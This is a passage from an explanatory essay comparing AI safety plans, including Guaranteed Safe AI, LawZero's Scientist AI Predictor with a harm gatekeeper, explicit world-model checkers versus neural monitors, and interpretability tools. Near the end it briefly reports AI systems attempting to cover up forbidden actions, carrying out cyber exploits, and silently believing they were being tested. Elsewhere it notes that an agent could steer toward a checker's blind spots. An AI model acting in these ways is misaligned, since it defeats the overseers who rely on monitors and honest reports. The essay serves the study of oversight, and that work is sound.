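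Cybersecurity also needs a much smaller world model than most subjects do. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of translating code from one language to another, the world model consists of the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can and cannot do. For climate, epidemics and the economy, Ammann suggests that researchers may have to check whether a model is consistent instead of correct. That is a much weaker test, since the alarm program that left out the power supply was consistent.

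### Scientist AI as first proposed

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and has since developed a separate plan. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, which is a neural network, answers questions by approximating an average over those theories:

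P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

The prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one is 10 bits longer and therefore 1,024 times less probable. If only the longer theory predicts that an action will cause a disaster, the probability of disaster, averaged over both theories, is about 0.1%. A gatekeeper with a limit of 0.01% would block the action, while a system that kept only the most probable theory would allow it.

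Bengio and colleagues expect the world model to be much simpler than the inference machine. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about chess. A system could therefore learn the world model from relatively little data, then use it to generate as many training examples for the inference machine as computing power allows. TabPFN is trained on invented tables in a similar way.

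But people already knew the rules of Go, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has generally been less successful when a system has to learn the world model. They also note that the training methods they favour had been tried only on short theories in particular subjects. Their near-term plan is less ambitious and starts with fine-tuning an existing frontier model to act as a gatekeeper.

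In this version, people could read the theories but not follow every answer. Bengio and colleagues expect that the inference machine's direct answers "will generally remain uninterpretable", although they are often more precise than the explanations. Similarly, a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water still judges by instinct how fast to pour it, and can't fully explain that judgement in words.

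### A safety case based on training

In July 2026 LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Bengio, published a safety case that depends much more on how the system is trained than on whether people can interpret it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network called the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true in a given context. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

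The training differs from that of a language model in two main ways. Software first sorts the data into facts and things people have said. Measurements, proofs and computational results count as facts. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards enters the data only as something the Flat Earth Society wrote, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true. The network is meant to explain what people write without learning to imitate them.

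The other difference is that the training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of an answer, and a separate program uses those forecasts as a gatekeeper. Before releasing an answer, the program calculates

rise in risk = logit P(harm | released) − logit P(harm | withheld)

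where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)). In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and releasing the answer has a 30% chance of causing harm. If the chance would otherwise be 1%, the rise is −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75. The program withholds the answer if the rise reaches a limit that the designers have chosen.

The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even behind this gatekeeper:

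P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group of randomly initialised networks whose answers are equally far from the correct posterior. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users, and the gatekeeper has to misjudge 100 messages to each. If each of these 10,000 errors had an independent 1% chance of occurring, the chance of all of them occurring would be 10^−20,000.

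That figure holds only if the errors are independent, which the theorem does not assume. A single flaw in a network could cause all 10,000 errors at once. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice. The theorem also measures harm by the Bayesian posterior rather than by what actually happens, so it offers no protection against dangers for which the data contain no evidence.

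### How much of the Predictor a person could read

In the mathematics behind the safety case, the world model is still a causal model. Bengio and colleagues say it covers too many statements to be a list of equations, so they describe it as a program that produces the equation for any statement on request. The trained system contains a network that estimates the answers an average over all such programs would give, rather than a program that people could read.

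The readable part comes from the Explainer, a second learned component. For a given question, it proposes statements that may be relevant, the Predictor estimates their probabilities, and the system combines the results. In the toxin example, the Explainer might propose "the person asking has access to a laboratory". Suppose the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.2, and puts the chance of harm at 0.5 if it is true and 0.01 if it is false. The answer is then

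0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108

A security officer who knows that the person works in a laboratory can see what is wrong, add that fact to the question and get a new answer. But all three probabilities come from the network, possibly without a stated reason for any of them. If the network generally underestimates how many people have access to laboratories, fixing that would take new data and more training, whereas an engineer could fix NET-VISA's map of earthquakes by editing a line.

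The Predictor can also answer without the Explainer, in which case there are no statements to read. Even when there are, Bengio and colleagues note that the network could hold information it cannot express in words. Their safety argument does not require people to be able to read everything in the network. LawZero's research page calls the system's predictions "transparent, auditable and verifiable", which fits the Explainer's statements better than the numbers attached to them. Most of this world model is not inspectable, if inspectable means that people can read, test and change its parts one at a time.

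### What has to be competitive

These plans differ in which component has to match its rivals:

| What must be competitive | Plans | Main rival |
|---|---|---|
| The whole AI system | Verified software in place of neural networks; Scientist AI as a research tool | The best general-purpose AI |
| Only the checker | Guaranteed Safe AI; the original Safeguarded AI; Scientist AI as a gatekeeper | A neural network trained to spot harmful actions |
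| A model of one narrow domain | Safeguarded AI since 2026 | Current engineering practice in that domain |

Some of the researchers behind Guaranteed Safe AI want to replace neural networks altogether. They propose using AI to extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code that a verifier can check. This code would have to do everything the network does. The history of speech recognition, translation and click prediction is discouraging, because companies with plenty of data repeatedly gave up readable components for small gains in accuracy.

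That history is less relevant to Scientist AI, because its Predictor is itself a neural network. TabPFN is a closer precedent. It learned from explicit models and then outperformed its rivals, but only on tabular data. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious in the technical paper, where competitive predictions depend on separate assumptions, which they have not yet tested by experiment.

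A checker's job is easier in one respect, because it only has to predict whether a proposed action would violate the specification, not write software or design a drug. But it has to be accurate enough that people will put up with it. Suppose an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A checker that catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will block about 10 harmful actions and 100 harmless ones. If a person needs 10 minutes to review each blocked action, reviewing them all will take more than 18 hours a day.

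Researchers also disagree about how capable a checker must be. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover only effects that matter to the specification. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a checker must be at least as capable as the AI system it guards, or that system could find ways around it.

There is little evidence on using explicit models as checkers. In gravitational-wave analysis, an explicit model can correct a neural network because physicists can calculate the likelihood. A checker for a general-purpose agent would have a much broader task, closer to Alexandria's. No explicit model appears to be in regular use to veto a general-purpose AI agent's actions.

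Explicit models have done best in narrow domains. Kalman filters have guided vehicles since the Apollo missions, TrueSkill has rated players for more than 20 years, and NET-VISA clearly outperformed the program it was meant to replace. Power grids, which Ammann lists among the programme's possible applications, are also a narrow domain, with known physics and a limited set of possible actions. The deployment of probabilistic models has little bearing on a firewall, however, because the proof would rely mainly on logic, and HACMS is better evidence for that kind of proof.

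Narrow models also protect only their own domains. A verified firewall could stop an AI system from breaking into a power station's network, but not from persuading an employee to give it a password.

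## Does the record count against these plans?

The pessimistic argument about these plans has three premises. The first is that explicit models did worse than neural networks wherever data were plentiful and the goal was only to predict well. The second is that a world model used for safety would have to predict about as well as the AI system it checks. The third is that the causes of the earlier failures still apply. If all three are true, a readable checker will either miss too much or block too much, and companies that use one will lose business to companies that don't.

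The 2023 essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* expresses the underlying worry more generally. It takes Sutton's Bitter Lesson to suggest that the fastest way to build more powerful systems will continue to reveal little about how they work.

### What the customers were buying

The claim about past defeats is mostly right. Neural networks outperformed explicit models in speech recognition, translation and weather simulation, and Bing replaced its Bayesian click predictor with a partly neural one. TrueSkill and NET-VISA are apparent exceptions, but nobody seems to have published a test of either against a neural network doing the same job. The record offers little support for a safety plan that needs an explicit model to beat a neural network on predictive accuracy alone when data is plentiful.

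It is less clear that these contests are the right comparison. Someone who dictates a text message wants the right words and gains nothing from a proof that errors are rare. Bing stood to make a fortune from small improvements in accuracy. Customers like these had little reason to pay for a guarantee, so a readable model with a guarantee has hardly ever competed against a more accurate network without one.

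Drug trials come closest. The FDA cares how often a useless drug would pass, and in its draft guidance it asks companies to justify their priors and submit their code. Companies do this work because they can't sell the drug otherwise. But the models are small, and most of a trial's cost comes from other things.

The preference for accuracy extends beyond companies. ECMWF, a public body whose forecasts affect people's safety, put a neural network into service once the network's forecasts were better, though it kept the physics-based system running. The nuclear test ban organisation chose an explicit model after 16 years of caution, but the alternative was a hand-tuned program, not a neural network.

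Regulation could create more customers for guarantees, though much would depend on what a regulator accepted as evidence. Waymo supports its safety claims with crash counts, and nobody needs to read a neural network to count crashes. Counting works badly for rare disasters. If a system completes n similar trials without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the disaster rate is about

3 / n

To show that fewer than one trial in a billion ends in disaster, a company would need about three billion trials without a disaster. An explicit model can, in principle, limit how likely an event is even if it has never happened, much as engineers calculate whether a bridge will survive an earthquake. So a rule that demanded strong evidence about rare, severe harms would favour explicit models much more than a rule about everyday errors would, provided the regulator trusted the model.

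### How much does a checker have to know?

When Dalrymple and colleagues presented their plan in 2024, readers on the forum LessWrong argued about how good the world model would have to be. One commenter was enthusiastic about research on readable models that predict well. But the commenter thought that building one by hand that was as smart as the AI system it checked was very likely "totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of AI labour. The commenter was less sure that proofs about such a model would also be unworkable, and said a weaker version of the plan might be salvageable.

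Joar Skalse, one of the paper's main authors, replied that the plan does not require this. The model need not be built by hand, and it only has to predict the variables in the safety specification, for the range of outputs that the AI system may produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the Earth's climate, and cryptographers can prove that a protocol is unbreakable, given some assumptions, without predicting what its users will do. His examples for AI include proving that a system will never copy itself to an external computer, communicate outside a trusted channel or tamper with a particular sensor.

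The commenter answered that the variables in a specification can depend on almost anything else. For example, a text-prediction model that only had to predict scientific papers, in lower case, would still need to understand the science.

Computer code was the hardest case in the discussion. Before approving a program, the checker has to tell harmless code from code that exploits a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. If it can't, it has to refuse all code. Making the checker more cautious doesn't help, and the commenter thought that telling the two kinds of code apart probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has.

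The alarm program gives each of them some support. It had to predict only one variable, whether the machine had a fault, and it went wrong because of a power supply that nobody had thought relevant. So a short specification doesn't show that a short model is enough. But one extra line fixed the problem, and the program still needed no information about the rest of the factory.

The commenter accepted that people can improve safety with formal checks on particular outputs, such as a proof that a piece of code has no hidden channel for leaking information. The remaining question was whether a world model would let anyone check something important that ordinary engineering tools can't. Skalse suggested a model of the human body detailed enough to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. Such a model could help check an AI system that designs drugs, even if it left out many things that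 system had learned. But nobody has such a model. Skalse added that nobody could run inference on it at a useful scale with current methods, although AI tools might plausibly make one possible before very long. Even a narrow specification can therefore require a model that is extremely hard to build and run.

The commenter also asked what use a readable world model would be if it were only as smart as GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Skalse agreed that it would not be much use for proving safety properties. A checker usually needs detailed knowledge of one subject, whereas GPT-3 covered a great many in little depth.

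Skalse had a better example in chess, where learning the rules is much easier than learning to play well. Suppose engineers train one network to predict what each move does to the board and another to play. They can estimate the first network's error rate by ordinary sampling, then try to prove that, if its predictions are right, no opponent can beat the second network within a certain number of moves. Such a proof covers every opposing strategy, including those human testers might never think of. Even a black-box world model can therefore support a stronger guarantee than testing alone.

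Skalse acknowledges that the player may exploit the model's errors. If the learned rules are wrong in 0.1% of sampled positions, a player trained to satisfy the checker could learn to steer towards those positions, and the average error rate would then be a poor measure of the risk. Skalse proposes comparing the model's predictions with what happens and switching the AI system to a safe mode when they disagree. That should work for a chess game or a slowly overheating machine, but it would be too late for an action that nobody can undo.

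A checker can therefore know far less than the AI system if the specification is as self-contained as the rules of chess. Specifications for network connections and sensor access are fairly close to that. A specification for an agent that writes software and sends messages to strangers is much less self-contained, and the commenter's argument is stronger in that case.

### Blocking 40% of the useful work

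A checker with too little knowledge can still stop harmful actions by blocking any action it can't show to be safe, but it may then block a great many actions.

Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which five are harmful. A cautious world model blocks all five, but it can clear only 600 of the 995 safe ones. It blocks the other 395, or about 40% of the useful work, and only one in 80 blocked actions is harmful.

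Whether the explicit checker is worth its cost depends on the harm it prevents. If each safe action is worth $1, the checker costs $395 and prevents five harms, so it is worth using if the average harm costs more than $79. But if a company could instead use a neural monitor that catches four of the five harmful actions and blocks only ten safe ones, switching to the explicit checker would cost another $385 to prevent one more harm. That is far too much to prevent a badly worded email, but very little to prevent a blackout. A company would also count only the part of the harm that it would have to pay for, so it might choose the monitor even where the explicit checker was better for everyone else. Liability laws could change that choice without mentioning world models.

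It also matters which safe actions the checker blocks, because an explicit checker that fails in one predictable area is much easier to work with than one that fails a little in every area. If it blocked safe actions at random, an agent would finish a ten-step task without interruption only about 0.6% of the time. If all 395 of the safe actions it blocked were messages to people outside the company, the agent could do its other work normally and leave those messages to staff.

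A company might send the 400 blocked actions to a second checker, such as the neural monitor, which would restore most of the lost work. But all five harmful actions are among the 400, so the monitor would still have to catch them, just as it would have done alone. If it misses one of the five either way, the explicit model has prevented no extra harm. The explicit model does shorten the list, so people could review each action more carefully. At ten minutes an action, reviewing 400 takes about 67 hours, compared with 167 for all 1,000.

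### A model of people

Many of the actions a checker could not clear would probably be ones whose effects depend on people. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) argues that a world model used for safety has to cover the human social world as well as the physical one, because AI systems can do unforeseen damage in both. Physicists can usually say where a theory applies, and a few assumptions explain a large amount of data. Theories in history, psychology and economics rarely have either advantage, and many imply that behaviour is unpredictable.

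Worden sees a partial way out in theories that openly predict a broad range of outcomes, at the cost of making the checker more conservative. That cost can be high. Suppose the checker blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, and an agent wants to send advice to a customer. One theory of how customers behave puts the chance of harm at 0.1%. Another, to which the model gives a 10% probability, puts it at 20%. The average is

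0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.021

The checker blocks the message even if the first theory is correct. It would clear the message only if the probability of the second theory fell below about 4.5%, and social science may not have the evidence to lower it that far.

Worden also wants the checker to represent what a user believes, and what the user and the AI system both take for granted in a conversation. Worden has built a working model of this kind in ordinary software, without a neural network, for simple conversations. But as Worden points out, people often misjudge what others think of them. A program based on how people guess at each other's thoughts would share that weakness.

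The record gives little reason for confidence in modelling human behaviour. The lockdown model of 2020 covered one kind of behaviour in 11 countries and was scrutinized by epidemiologists around the world, yet it could not separate the effect of government orders from people's own growing caution. Skalse would rather keep human behaviour out of the world model where possible. That may be feasible for a specification about sensors and network connections, but such a specification leaves out manipulation and fraud, which are among the things people most want a checker to prevent.

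### Cheap to write, expensive to audit

Some of the reasons explicit models lost to deep learning no longer apply. Language models have made programs easy to write, and amortised inference has made some queries very fast, including those in gravitational-wave analysis.

But fast approximate inference suits astronomy better than safety. An astronomer can tolerate a network that misses an improbable region of the posterior, but a safety checker may be needed precisely to find a disaster in that region. Checking by simulation is slow for the same reason that counting crashes is. To show that a proposed action has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the computer would need about three million simulated runs without harm. At one second per run, that would take 35 days for a single action, although parallel computers and better sampling could shorten it. A proof might make the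 runs unnecessary. The commenter on LessWrong was very sceptical of this too, arguing that a model too slow to run on many inputs is even harder to prove things about.

False assumptions also remain a problem. A language model has more information about power supplies than the average statistician, so it may leave out fewer causes. But someone still has to audit the programs it writes, because a program can score well for fit to the data even when it leaves out causes, and training on such scores can produce programs that inflate their scores artificially, as happened in the experiments on likelihood hacking.

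Thirty people, each reading 200 lines an hour, could read a million-line model in about a month. Understanding how its parts affect one another would take much longer. A model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs of them, and spending ten minutes on each pair would take one person about 40 years.

A programmer could design the model so that each component interacts directly with at most five others, which leaves no more than 2,500 interacting pairs and about ten weeks of work. But the alarm program's mistake was a missing link. To catch that kind of mistake, an auditor also has to check the pairs that the program treats as unrelated, which brings the total back to half a million. Language models could go through these quickly and pass the suspicious ones to people, but those people would then be relying on a neural network to identify the suspicious pairs.

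A million-line model could still be usefully inspectable, because an engineer could find the part that deals with power supplies, then read, test and change it. People already work this way on game engines and epidemic simulators that no single person fully understands. This is an advantage over a neural network when somebody has to repair a fault. But a safety guarantee depends on every assumption it uses, so being able to check any one part is not enough unless someone has checked them all.

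Skalse expects that, at least in some domains, some parts would have to remain unreadable for the whole to be competitive. A readable program that does the job may not exist, or may be too hard to find even with the help of powerful AI. Skalse would accept a large collection of simple rules of thumb as long as people could understand each one, even if its only justification was that it usually works. PoE-World's hundreds of small programs are roughly such a collection. CASSANDRA has the opposite compromise, with a readable overall structure and neural networks for the details.

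Time is another obstacle. In an interview with Wiblin, Bengio argues that Scientist AI need not cost more than current systems and could be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin also reports the critics' reply that the design may arrive too late to matter, because frontier AI is advancing so fast and is so expensive to match. ARIA cancelled its plan for specialised AI before the work had begun, which gives the critics' concern some weight.

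### Reading the trained network instead

Interpretability researchers leave the neural network as it is and try to work out what it is doing. This could give people something they can read without making them accept a less accurate model. If it succeeded completely, people would have much less need for a separate world model, because they could look up what the network itself predicted would happen.

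For years, the leading view was that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixture into features that each had one meaning. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing the original activity at a single layer of a language model with the best autoencoders' reconstruction usually made predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The readable substitute was less accurate, as in speech recognition, but here it doesn't have to produce the answers. It can run beside the original network as a monitor, where its errors affect only the monitoring.

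Two leading teams have since moved away from explaining whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts more effort into work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

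One reason for the change is that companies increasingly need to know why an AI system misbehaved. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Another reason is that newer models reveal less in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

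*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates a network's internal activity into ordinary sentences. The method starts with two copies of the language model being studied. The first receives a list of numbers from inside the original model and writes a description of it. The second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate recovery, so the description has to carry information about what the numbers represent.

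This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or easy to read, so the two copies could end up using words differently from the way people do. Even so, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods. A checker needs something close to this, because the danger may come from something an AI system has worked out but not reported. Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

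Some researchers remain ambitious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons were never too mixed up to interpret. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are still not understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure, though it used older tools on an older model.

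Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In a reply titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks it reasonable to expect at least some of the work to transfer to the leading companies' models, but points out that outsiders can't tell because those designs are secret.

Even a complete list of what every neuron does would not guarantee how a network will behave. Worden imagines a multiplication program that looks up its answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. It could pass 120 tests and fail the next one, whereas someone who knows the method inside an ordinary calculator can prove that it works for every pair of numbers. Worden thinks nobody will ever have a theory like that for a large neural network, because the theory would be only a list of billions of weights. Cammarata's results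 suggest that much shorter descriptions exist, so "ever" seems too strong if those results hold up, although they do not yet let anyone prove what a network will never do.

In the LessWrong discussion, Skalse expected building a good world model to be hard, but no harder than the problems in other alignment research, such as interpretability. Two of the best-known interpretability teams have since put other work first because they found complete explanations so hard to produce, which makes the comparison less reassuring than it was in 2024.
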